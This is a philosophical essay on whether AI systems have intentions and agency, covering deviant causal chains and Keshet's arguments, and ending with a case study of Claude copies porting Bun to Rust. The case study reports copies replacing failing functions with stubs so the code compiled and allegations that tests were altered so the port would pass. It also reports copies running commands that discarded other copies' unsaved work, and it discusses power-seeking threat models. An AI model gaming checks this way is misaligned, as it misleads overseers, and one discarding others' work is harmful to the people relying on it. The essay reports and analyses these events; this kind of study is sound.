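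Language models may have more evidence about causes than such correlations. Their training text includes reports of experiments and explicit claims about causes, such as the one about droughts in Murcia. A language-model agent can also intervene, for example by changing a line of code and seeing whether the error goes away. Someone who accepts Pearl's view could reply that learning what people write about causes isn't the same as understanding causation. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about language models is controversial.

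If Pearl is right, that is also a problem for Ward and colleagues' method, which assumes that the system has a causal model. But they cite a result by Richens and Everitt which implies that a system can adapt near-optimally to a wide enough range of changes only if it has learned an approximate causal model. Evidence that a system adapts this well would therefore count against the second step of Tiehen's argument.

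The third step depends on the view that people understand minds using a causal theory. Tiehen sets aside the alternative, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that people simulate others' mental states using their own minds. He concedes that language models do fairly well on standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but argues that they probably use a different mechanism from humans.

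Investigators could test whether a system has intentions about mental states by varying whether a person already has the belief it is asked to bring about. For example, they could ask it to make sure Ann knows that her meeting has moved to room 4. In one version, Ann has read a notice about the change, and in another, the notice is lying unopened on her desk. A system that intends Ann to know should stop in the first case and contact her in the second. It might have learned to react to the word "unopened", so the investigators should also try a version in which Ann hasn't opened the notice but has heard the news from a colleague.

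Language models could fail every such test and still be agents, because a system that can't intend to change what Ann believes might still intend to book room 4.

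## Why meeting the conditions does not prove agency

A system meets every condition in the test if investigators find beliefs, desires and intentions in it and show that these states cause its behaviour. But the standard theory also requires the states to cause the behaviour in the right way, and nobody has managed to say exactly what that way is.

### The climber and the guest

In 1973 Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause the movement, but he never chooses to let go.

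Requiring an intention as well does not make the conditions sufficient. A guest at a party wants to distract the others, believes that dropping his glass of wine would do it, and decides to drop it. The decision makes him so nervous that the glass slips out of his hand. His intention to drop the glass caused it to fall, but he dropped it by accident.

Philosophers call this *basic deviance*, because the person performs no action at all. In *consequential deviance*, the person does something intentionally but the result happens by a fluke. In Davidson's example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. Although the man fired intentionally, he didn't kill his enemy intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, philosophers usually handle cases like this by pointing out that the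 result didn't happen as the agent planned, but they have no standard solution to basic deviance.

The climber is still an agent, because on other occasions he can let go of a rope on purpose. A creature whose intentions only ever caused its movements by unnerving it, as his did, would show that the conditions aren't sufficient for agency. For example, its intention to raise its arm might make it panic, and the panic might make its arm shoot up. Its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause its movements, but it would never act. To be an agent, an AI system must therefore be able to carry out its intentions in the right way, as well as have them.

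### Guidance, sensitivity and content

One common repair requires the intention to guide the movement throughout, not just start it. A man who lets go of a rope on purpose controls his fingers as they open, whereas the climber doesn't. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser's version requires the agent to follow a plan contained in the intention. The gunman's plan didn't include pigs, so by this standard he didn't kill intentionally.

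Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that one can always invent a new accident to fit the plan. Suppose the gunman planned to kill his victim by hitting her in the chest. The bullet hits her chest, but she is wearing a bulletproof vest. The impact knocks her over, and she falls on a knife and dies. A more detailed plan would rule out the knife but not the next accident, and eventually the plan would contain more detail than anyone has in mind. Even a perfect match with the plan isn't enough. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero took control of it halfway. Di Nucci thinks the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

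Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, explains why adding detail to a plan doesn't rule out deviant causal chains. Plans leave most details open, just as Flaubert's novel doesn't specify whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. Events always settle these details somehow. Some ways of settling them are harmless, while others make the chain deviant, as when a gunman misses his victim but the shot stampedes wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Neither kind need contradict anything in the plan. Keil adds that a causal theorist can't simply require the agent to stay in control, because the theory is supposed to explain control in terms of causes.

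Another repair requires the action to be sensitive to what the agent intends and knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the climber fails this condition because he would have let go in the same way even if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch fastening it to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would have pulled harder or undone the latch.

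The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case that seems to meet the condition without being an action. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. If the man had intended something else, his body would have moved differently. But *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) explains that many philosophers deny that the man acts, because it is up to the neurophysiologist how his body moves. The condition could also require that the causal chain not pass through anyone else's choice, but it is controversial whether a chain that does so always prevents the first person from acting.

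Markus Schlosser proposed in 2007 that an intention has to cause the movement *in virtue of its content*, meaning because of what it is an intention to do. He thought nervousness breaks this connection because it has no content of its own. Di Nucci objects that the climber became nervous because he was thinking of dropping a man. An intention to have a drink after the climb wouldn't have loosened his grip.

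Schlosser could answer that any equally upsetting thought would have had the same effect, even one unrelated to letting go. McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, defends a solution that may help here. It relies on the principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means roughly that the cause should include what made the difference and leave out what didn't. McDonnell argues that three well-known deviant chains violate this principle. Proportionality seems less useful in the neurophysiologist case, since the exact content of the man's intention does make a difference to how his body moves.

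### Whether control could replace intention

Di Nucci thinks philosophers should stop trying to repair the causal theory and define action by control instead. He takes his notion of control from Harry Frankfurt, who described a driver coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he does nothing, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to brake or steer if necessary. By contrast, the climber can't do anything about his grip once it starts to slip.

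If guidance of this kind is enough for agency and doesn't require intentions, the first premise of the argument against machine agency is false. A system without intentions could then be an agent if it monitored what it was doing and could correct it.

Mele replies that the driver couldn't be satisfied with the car's movement unless he had some desire or intention about it. Di Nucci answers that an intention to get home would be enough, so the driver needn't intend to coast. That is a good answer for this driver, but because he still intends something, it doesn't show that a thing with no intentions could guide its own behaviour. Frankfurt's walking spider is better evidence that one could, at least for people confident that the spider has no intentions.

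### A plan that crashes the program

An AI agent looks after a company's server. It finds that an indexing program, which reads every new file to make it searchable, is using too much memory, and it decides to stop the program. It first writes a plan in a new file: save the program's settings, warn the users, then send the command to stop it. But the indexing program has a bug that makes it crash on any file longer than 4,000 characters. The plan is 5,200 characters long, so the program crashes before the agent sends any command.

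The agent wanted the program to stop, believed that a command would stop it, and intended to send one. These states led it to write a plan, which was so long that it crashed the program. But the agent didn't stop the program intentionally, since any text of the same length would have crashed it.

If the system wrote the plan intentionally, it is like the gunman. It acted, and its action led to the result it wanted, but not in the way it planned. The system would then be an agent despite the accident. If it writes its plans automatically while deciding what to do, it is more like the climber. One such crash would show little about whether it is an agent, but a system whose plans only ever had effects through their length would never act.

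The repairs give the right result here. The crash wasn't sensitive to the plan's content, because an equally long plan to leave the program running would also have crashed it. The agent also didn't guide the crash. After saving the file, it couldn't have kept the program running by changing its mind, whereas the coasting driver could have braked. McDonnell's principle implies that the length of the file made the difference.

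The philosopher David Armstrong compared deviance to a computer that reaches a result through a malfunction rather than through standard computing practices. Keil objects that nothing goes wrong in the climber's practical reasoning, and that there is no natural division between normal and deviant causal chains. Similarly, a drug's side effects are just the effects that nobody wanted. Armstrong's idea works better for the AI agent, because its developers decided how its plans should take effect. The network writes a command, and an ordinary program carries it out. The crash didn't happen that way. But Armstrong's idea doesn't help with deviance inside the network, where training produced the connections between states and outputs and no developer specified a normal route.

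In practice, a human operator could play the role of Peacocke's neurophysiologist by reading the agent's plans, deciding whether he agrees, and typing the commands himself. The result would match the plan and would have been different if the plan had been different, but the operator would be the one who stopped the program. An ordinary program that carries out every command doesn't decide whether to agree, so it is more like a nerve than a neurophysiologist. An operator who can only veto commands is harder to classify. Di Nucci discusses a version of the shooting in which Ian's aim is good and the superhero stands by without intervening, and suggests that both may then have guidance.

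### A plan that has no effect

A written plan can also describe an action without causing it. Suppose training has given the agent a habit of stopping any program that uses more than 90% of the memory, and it would have sent the command whatever plan it had written. In the crash, by contrast, the plan did cause the program to stop, but in the wrong way.

Investigators can tell these cases apart by changing the plan. Each column of the table is a different version of the case, and only the first version has the bug.

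| Change to the plan | Its length crashes the program | The agent follows it | It has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with an equally long plan to leave the program running | The program crashes | The program keeps running | The agent stops the program |
| Shorten it to 900 characters but keep the same steps | The agent stops the program | The agent stops the program | The agent stops the program |

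Checking only that the agent follows its plan would not reveal the difference, because in the original case the program stops in all three versions.

An agent may have had an intention even if its written plan had no effect on what it did. A state inside the network might have determined what the agent would do before it wrote anything. But investigators could no longer use the plan to show that the agent had an intention or what that intention was.

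The evidence on whether models' stated reasoning drives what they do is mixed. Two studies suggest that it sometimes doesn't. Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers, and the models wrote reasoning to justify those answers. Tang and colleagues' models said they would create reminders but never did. On the other hand, Arghal and colleagues could predict their model's next move better after it had reasoned in writing than before. The model may have partly chosen its move while writing, or writing may have made a choice it had already made easier to detect.

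Even when a model's reasoning omits the nudge that led to its answer, as Turpin found, that reasoning can still help produce the answer. The nudge might lead the model to write a bad argument, which might then lead it to the wrong conclusion. Similarly, someone who reads a flattering review before buying a car may list the car's virtues and decide based on that list, forgetting that the review suggested it. Turpin's result for short answers may also not apply to agents that follow a plan over many steps, because such an agent may have only the plan to guide its next step.

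### When a useful theory is enough

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit note that some people want explanations in social science to identify the most basic mechanisms at work, while others want whatever description is most useful for predicting events and intervening in them. List and Pettit side with the second group. A complete physical description of a company's staff might in principle predict whether the company will raise its prices, but nobody could use it, whereas knowing the company's goals and beliefs is often enough to make the prediction.

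This lets them answer the problem of deviance. If ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to a system usually predicts what it will do, a few odd cases in which those states cause the behaviour by accident are no reason to give up the theory. A company deciding whether to let the server agent run unsupervised mainly needs to know whether it forms plans to stop programs and usually carries them out. If the company is worried about harm, it may also prefer a theory that counts too many systems as agents over one that misses some.

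The reply is less convincing when someone wants to explain a particular event. An engineer investigating the crash could waste days studying the agent's goals when the fault was a limit on file length. Changing those goals might well not prevent another crash, because the next long file could be about something else. List and Pettit care about intervening as well as predicting, so by their own criterion the engineer has reason to find out how the plan caused the crash.

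A theory that predicts well in familiar situations can also fail in new ones. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* illustrates this with Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means using it as a basis for action whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept during a trial that her client is innocent, but not trust him with her savings. Both states could guide behaviour and pass the same internal checks, so the paper recommends varying the evidence and the practical stakes to tell them apart. Similarly, someone who wants to rely on a system's intentions in new situations should check that those intentions do not succeed only by luck.

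The paper also lists questions that people hope to answer by studying language models' mental states, including how to steer the models, whether their behaviour is predictable, and what, if anything, we owe them. List and Pettit's criterion suits the first two. It isn't clear that the criterion can answer the third, because a description could help us control a system without capturing anything that matters morally.

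### Whether something further is missing

Suppose a system passes every part of the test and its intentions reliably cause its actions without any flukes. Some philosophers would still object that its states aren't really about anything, or that it can't treat its actions as its own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes both objections to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. His argument goes roughly like this:

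1. Only an agent capable of bearing commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither of the things that premise 2 requires, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore they can't be morally responsible.

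**Premise 1.** Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, and he thinks this is because only the deceiver acts on a commitment. But someone having a seizure isn't acting at all, so the contrast would be just as clear if responsibility required only agency. A toddler who grabs another child's toy is a better example, because she acts but we don't hold her responsible the way we would an adult.

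In Premise 2, intentionality means being about something, and it has no special connection with intending. When someone sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only *derived* intentionality, because its reading means something only to the people who use it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken.

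Keshet also sets a stricter standard for commitment than Bratman, who requires only control and persistence. Keshet's example is a person who intends to keep a promise, understands herself as bound by it, and can recognise whether she has kept it. A system could pass every test for persistent plans and still not be committed in Keshet's sense.

**Premise 3.** Keshet thinks free will consists of acting for reasons and treating one's actions as one's own, and doesn't require unpredictability. He therefore thinks that picking tokens at random can't give a model free will. By the same reasoning, a system that met his conditions would have free will even if its behaviour were predictable.

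**Premise 4** is the most contentious, and Keshet gives several arguments for it. One is that training rewards a network for capturing statistical patterns in text, not for grasping what the text means. Another comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. Keshet grants that some models also process images and sound, but cites evidence that they rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. He also argues that these systems have no single point of view from which to endorse or disown what they produce. For example, a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two.

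These arguments leave room for doubt. Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training, but developers now also train many models by rewarding text the models generate. Errors about images show only that a model's contact with the world is limited. A model that sends a command and reads the error message also does more than relate words to one another. The inconsistency about promises may depend on which system one has in mind, because two conversations with the same network might count as two agents.

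### Where a state came from and what it does

The usual reply to the charge of derived intentionality is that a state's origin need not determine what it does. A thermostat's reading turns on the heating even when nobody is there to interpret it, whereas a thermometer's reading has no effect until someone looks at it. This shows that a state can guide a device without an observer, though not that a thermostat has beliefs. The Othello network's internal representation of the board is a more complex example, because changing it changed the network's predictions about legal moves.

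Even states with derived meaning can be accurate or inaccurate. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false, although the names in them refer only derivatively. If the server agent's records list a program as using 95% of the memory when it is using 40%, the agent may stop the wrong program, regardless of who gave the records their meaning.

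Keshet could accept all of this. He doesn't claim that intrinsic intentionality needs a biological origin, and he allows that it may have a physical basis. He denies that a functional role makes a state meaningful *for the system*. But his only reply to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, is that having the same inputs and outputs doesn't establish such meaning. Many functionalists would agree, because they also care about how internal states cause one another. To answer them, Keshet would have to say what a state with the right internal role could still lack. One candidate is having something at stake for the system, which Barandiaran and Almendros think is impossible if the system doesn't have to keep itself going. Another is conscious experience. Either would add a new condition to the test, and that condition would need its own defence.

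An example from the debate about free will also suggests that origins matter less for agency than for responsibility. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines a Professor Plum who decides to murder Ms White. In one version, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, making him more selfish and guaranteeing his decision. In another, they created him and programmed him to reason selfishly but don't interfere afterwards. Pereboom means Plum to be an agent who acts intentionally in both versions but isn't free or morally responsible in either.

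Buckareff disagrees about the button. He argues that it makes Plum like the man whose body the neurophysiologist moves, so Plum doesn't even act intentionally. But he objects only to the direct interference, and doesn't think causes outside a person's control undermine intentional agency in general. An AI system that developers have trained and left to work by itself is more like the programmed Plum. If Buckareff is right, researchers who steer a model's activations towards a particular word may be preventing it from acting intentionally in that run, but this wouldn't show that it can't act intentionally when they leave it alone.

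### Responsible agency and agency in general

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than agency. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) also treats ethical agency, the extent to which an agent can act as a moral decision-maker, as narrower than agency in general. Keshet says that responsibility for AI systems remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. That could be true even if the systems are agents, just as a dog's owner may be responsible when the dog bites a visitor.

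Keshet also writes more broadly that the usual arguments don't establish "genuine agency" in language models. His premises would show that language models aren't agents at all only if every kind of agency required intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Few people would accept that agents must attribute actions to themselves and answer for them, because this would exclude cats and toddlers. Requiring intrinsic intentionality is more plausible, because a cat's perception of a bird doesn't seem to get its meaning from anyone else. But Keshet would then need a way to tell when a state means something to the system that has it, and his examples of the dog in the yard and the thermometer don't provide one for the cases in between.

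## A full assessment of one coding system

In May 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner had copies of the language model Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the job took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripts that run many copies of Claude in a loop and give each one a role. Up to 64 copies worked at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them.

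Sumner describes the work in unusual detail, including what went wrong, which makes it good material for the test. But he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral observer. Outsiders have confirmed part of his account. Claude Code, the Anthropic tool he used, runs on Bun. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so the translated Bun does seem to be in everyday use. Sumner also reports that no tests were skipped or deleted. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade article, say that someone altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, which could be true even if none were skipped or deleted.

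### What counts as the system

Most copies of Claude handled one file or one batch of errors and then stopped. Typically one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The system to test could therefore be one copy, one workflow, or the whole arrangement of copies, scripts and shared files. It could also be that arrangement plus Sumner, but then investigators would find his intentions in the records and credit them to the software.

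*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core joined to ordinary software, with much of the information that controls the work stored outside the model. The port fits this description because the translation guide, the lists of errors and the order of the steps were all in files and scripts. The best candidate is therefore the whole system without Sumner, from the first workflow until he merged the new code into Bun. Sumner often changed a workflow by asking Claude to edit it. His requests count as outside input, and Claude's edits count as the system's actions.

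### Beliefs and desires

In one case, a copy of Claude wrote code that handed a piece of memory to a library to close. The compiler, which translates source code and rejects some kinds of error, accepted the code. A reviewing copy then pointed out that the library closes things slightly later, after the program would already have released the memory, so the memory would be released twice. Claude corrected the code. Something in the system represented how the code would behave and changed what the system did, which is good evidence of something like a belief, but it isn't enough for agency. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a system can represent future outcomes without having the goals, beliefs and desires that people associate with intentional agency.

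Some of the system's mistakes also look like false beliefs. In Zig, the command `assert` always runs the code inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks similar, but the compiler removes it, along with everything inside it, from the version users get. Claude translated `assert` as `debug_assert!`, which removed a step that Bun's development server needed. Someone who believed the two commands did the same thing would make this mistake, but so would someone who swapped in the similar-looking command without any belief about it. The mistake alone can't show which happened, and Sumner doesn't report that anyone examined Claude's activations during the port.

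The evidence that the system has desires is weaker. Sumner writes that the copy of Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", whereas the copy reviewing it wants to find problems. He separated the two roles for this reason, and the reviewers caught many bugs. List would count the usefulness of this description as evidence that it is true. But the two copies also had different information. The writer had the original file, the plan and its own reasoning, while the reviewer had only the changes and an instruction to assume they were wrong. Investigators could also give a reviewer the writer's reasoning and see whether it became more lenient, but Sumner reports no such comparison.

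The system also once took Sumner's instructions too literally. He asked for every unit of the code to compile, and Claude replaced some of the failing functions with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the job. This behavior fits the aim of removing errors better than the aim of producing a working port. It stopped within hours of Sumner changing the instructions. The change doesn't show that the system's aims varied arbitrarily with wording, because the new instructions ruled out something the old ones had allowed.

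The dispute about altered tests raises the same question. A system that wanted the tests to pass might change the tests, while one that wanted Bun to behave as before would change the code. Investigators would have to find out who changed each altered test and why.

### Intentions on three readings

The table gives a provisional result for each reading of "intention".

| Reading | Evidence from the port | What remains unknown | Result |
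|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directing state | The loops worked through errors and failing tests until none were left | How much of the steering came from Claude and how much from the scripts | Pass |
| Decision | Claude settled open questions about the translation and wrote down the answers for later copies | Whether different answers would have led to different code | Probable pass |
| Plan-state | The guides lasted for days, and reviewers checked that code followed them | Whether the system could have kept or revised its plan without Sumner | Unsettled |

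The system worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and later reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. But a simple script can keep handing out errors until none are left, so passing on this reading is weak evidence of agency. So is the number of changes the system made, which was 6,502 excluding merges. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues more generally that being able to perform more actions doesn't make a system more of an agent.

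*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman, says that agents with intentions keep track of whether their attempts succeed. Sumner had told the copies not to run the compiler themselves, partly because it was slow, so a copy that fixed an error couldn't check whether the fix had worked. Only the workflow could check, because it ran the compiler and saved the errors to a file, so a test of single copies would have missed this ability.

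The best evidence that the system made decisions concerns how long each piece of data stays valid. Rust code has to make this clear, but the Zig code had often left it implicit. One workflow proposed an answer for every field of every data structure, two reviewers challenged it, and the resulting answers went into a shared file. Later copies wrote code from this file, and reviewers checked that they had followed it. A reviewer could object if a writer ignored the file, so the file probably did affect the final code.

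Investigators could confirm this by changing a few entries and checking whether the code changed to match. Repeating the whole port would be expensive, since Sumner puts the cost of running Claude at about $165,000, but a smaller port would be enough. Anthropic reports that its developers recently moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, and some of these had only tens of thousands of lines.

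It is harder to say whether the system had plan-states. Sumner and Claude worked out the translation guide in a three-hour discussion, and it then constrained thousands of separate runs. But Sumner had decided to translate everything at once and keep Bun's structure, and he started each stage. The copies were carrying out a plan whose final purpose he hadn't settled. Techzine reports that on 5 May, a day after they began producing code in bulk, he was still suggesting publicly that Bun might never use it.

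Sumner also stepped in when the plan failed. About two minutes into the full run, some copies used commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, including other copies' work. A team with a shared plan would normally have agreed on how to avoid this. Claude added a rule against such commands only when Sumner asked for one.

One of the bugs looks like a forgotten intention. A copy set a storage limit to 64 where the original code had 2,048, and noted in a comment that 64 was a stand-in until "Phase B". Nothing in the system made sure that the number was replaced, and nobody replaced it in time. Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects ran out. One such lapse doesn't show that the system couldn't hold a plan, since people forget things too. Sumner counts 19 known bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed, and most of the others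 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

### How far a result should move the verdict

None of these results is conclusive, so an investigator has to decide how much to change her mind. The following calculations use assumed inputs, which nobody has measured for the Bun system or any other.

Suppose she has 100 coding systems and assumes that 30 of them are agents. If intention is necessary for agency, all 30 have intentions. Suppose half of the 70 non-agents, 35 systems, have them too. Then 65 systems pass, and 30 of those are agents:

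30 ÷ (30 + 35) = 46%

A pass therefore raises the probability that a system is an agent from 30% to 46%. If every non-agent also passed, as might happen with goal-directing states, the probability would stay at 30%.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 10 of the 100 systems were agents, 45 non-agents would also pass, and the probability that a system that passed was an agent would be 10 ÷ 55 = 18%. If 50 were agents, it would be 50 ÷ 75 = 67%. Doctors can find out how common a disease is by using a more reliable test on a sample of people. Nobody can do this for agency, because philosophers disagree about which systems are agents even when they know all the facts about how the systems work.

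The test for intentions can also be wrong. Suppose that 50 of the 100 systems have intentions, and that the method detects 80% of real intentions but also reports intentions in 10% of the systems that lack them. It misses 10 of the 50 systems with intentions and correctly clears 45 of the others. Of the 55 negative results, 10 are therefore mistaken:

10 ÷ (10 + 45) = 18%

A negative result lowers the probability of intention from 50% to 18%. Suppose a second method is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. On average, it will miss 2 of the 10 systems whose intentions the first method missed, and clear 40.5 of the 45 that the first method correctly cleared. Two negative results would then leave a probability of 2 ÷ 42.5, or about 5%. But if both methods search only the system's files, they will both miss an intention that exists only in the network's activations,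 and the second negative result may barely lower the probability.

Finally, the investigator might be unsure whether agency requires intention at all. Suppose she is 60% confident that it does, and thinks that otherwise beliefs and desires are enough. She then examines a system that she knows has beliefs and desires but no intentions. If intention is necessary, the system can't be an agent, and if it isn't, the system is one:

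(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) = 40%

She already knows that the system has no intentions, so only an argument about what agency requires, and not further experiments on the system, could reduce this 40%.

She can combine the last two calculations. Suppose she knows that a system has beliefs and desires, gives it an even chance of having intentions, and assumes that all three together are enough for agency. Before the test, the probability that it is an agent is (0.6 × 0.5) + 0.4 = 70%. After a negative result from a fairly good test, the probability is (0.6 × 0.18) + 0.4 = 51%, so the system is still slightly more likely than not to be an agent.

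### How the purpose sets the threshold

Whether 51% is high enough to treat a system as an agent depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the system is an agent, *M* the harm from missing an agent, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Treating the system as an agent has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 10% if missing an agent is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if the reverse is true. A system with a 40% chance of being an agent would therefore be treated as one in the first case but not in the second.

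The purpose also affects which conditions matter. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might look for *agentic planning*, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines as using a model of the world to plan how to achieve one's objectives and then carrying out the plan. Carlsmith's standard examples are human activities such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. He doesn't require any particular internal mechanism, only something close enough to this kind of thinking to justify similar predictions.

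By this definition, MuZero and some self-driving cars are agentic planners, while thermostats and forest fires aren't. A system that writes plans qualifies only if it writes them to choose actions that promote its objectives. It can qualify even if it plans only when someone gives it a task and consists of many parts that aren't planners themselves. The Bun system therefore probably qualifies, although its plan-states are in doubt. It followed its translation guide and corrected the results, and describing it as an agentic planner predicts its behaviour fairly well.

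Carlsmith adds two conditions for the systems that worry him most. They must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as engineering or hacking, and they must understand what they would gain from power over people. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, which is relevant to the first condition, but his account contains no evidence about the second. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also treats it as an open question whether a sufficiently capable system has to be an agent.

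A system that fails every version of the test can still do harm. A command that discards unsaved work destroys it whether or not the loss was intended, and computer viruses spread and do damage without being agents in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith compares ordinary accidents to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. He thinks harm from systems that don't seek power is easier to contain, because it is limited by the power they already have. That limit is less reassuring for a system with access to widely used software, which already has considerable power.

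Some precautions work whether or not the system is an agent. Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and asking Claude to be careful wasn't enough. Sumner had the operating system limit the tests' memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times, partly because it ran out of disk space.

Moral standing raises different questions. Long and colleagues distinguish a *moral patient*, which matters for its own sake, from a *moral agent*, which can have duties to others. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. On some theories, it is bad for a being to have its desires frustrated even if it never feels the frustration. If Sumner's remark about what the writing copies want were literally true, these theories might imply that each rejection of their code made them slightly worse off. Other theories hold that a state is a desire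 only if it feels like something to have it, or that frustrated desires matter only in conscious beings.

Long and colleagues don't recommend simply erring on the side of caution, because wrongly denying AI systems moral standing could lead people to mistreat them in enormous numbers, while wrongly granting it could lead people to sacrifice human or animal interests for nothing. To illustrate how to estimate the chance that a system is conscious, they multiply a 30–50% chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness by a 30–50% chance that a given system is conscious if so, which gives 9–25%. This is strictly a minimum, because it leaves out any chance that the system is conscious for some other reason. An investigator who also needs the probability of agency has to estimate it separately.

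For responsibility, the threshold for calling a system an agent should usually be high, because blaming the software can help people avoid blame. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) warns that calling AI systems independent agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them. In the Bun case, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and then merged the code. A user whose project hit the file-name limit would have a complaint against the Bun team whether or not Claude is an agent.

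Keshet would add that the software can't be responsible, because it doesn't treat its actions as its own. Chai and Railton require less for being held accountable. The law can fine a corporation or break it up although it has no unified self, and they think AI agents could be held accountable similarly. But a fine works on a corporation because it has money and acts to keep it. The Bun system had no money, and most of its copies stopped running before anyone discovered their mistakes.

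### The same system with goals of its own

The Bun system has since become somewhat more independent. A program feeds Bun unusual inputs around the clock and automatically sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that 2,475 proposed changes from the project's automated account were waiting for approval on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Claude now starts some jobs without a new request from a person, but people still set its goals and decide which changes to accept.

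Suppose a future version can also choose its own goals. After finishing the port, it notices that about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its protections against memory errors. It writes in a file that it will reduce this share, works toward that goal between the tasks people give it, and gives up the goal when further reductions would make Bun slower.

The system being tested would now include this file and would continue to exist between tasks. The evidence for beliefs and the results for goal-directing states and decisions would hardly change. The result for plan-states would change from unsettled to a probable pass if the file guided the work and the system could revise it without help.

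The evidence of desires would be stronger too. *AI Narrative Breakdown* objects that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, but this version would have chosen its own goal. A critic could reply that its developers trained it to choose goals of that kind. But people don't choose their first desires either, and Chai and Railton say the general idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside. However, *AI Narrative Breakdown* also requires a conscious decision, which a file of goals doesn't provide.

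The probabilities need a different calculation here, because keeping one's own goals between tasks is probably not necessary for agency. Suppose again that 30 of 100 systems are agents, and that 60% of the agents keep their own goals between tasks but only 10% of the non-agents do. Then 18 agents and 7 non-agents keep their goals, so a system that keeps them has an 18 ÷ 25 = 72% chance of being an agent. A system that doesn't still has a 12 ÷ 75 = 16% chance. If developers started adding self-written goal files to every product, the 72% would fall to 18 ÷ 53, or 34%, once half of the non-agents had them.

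Lasting goals wouldn't change Carlsmith's classification, since he doesn't require a planner to have them, but his worry about power would apply more strongly. A system whose goal is to improve the code next month has a use for continued access to the company's servers, whereas one whose only goal is to finish a port has no use for that access afterwards.

Moral standing would also be a more serious question, because deleting the file might frustrate a lasting desire. If the system could also examine its goals and change them because it disapproved of them, it would come closer to being a reflective agent. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) lists this kind of self-reflection as one condition for personhood, and he knew of no work that had tested AI systems for it.

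The system would be a better candidate for responsibility than before, but the company would still have chosen to let it set its own goals and keep working on them without being asked. If the system then broke something, the company would have to answer for that choice and for any decision to accept the code.
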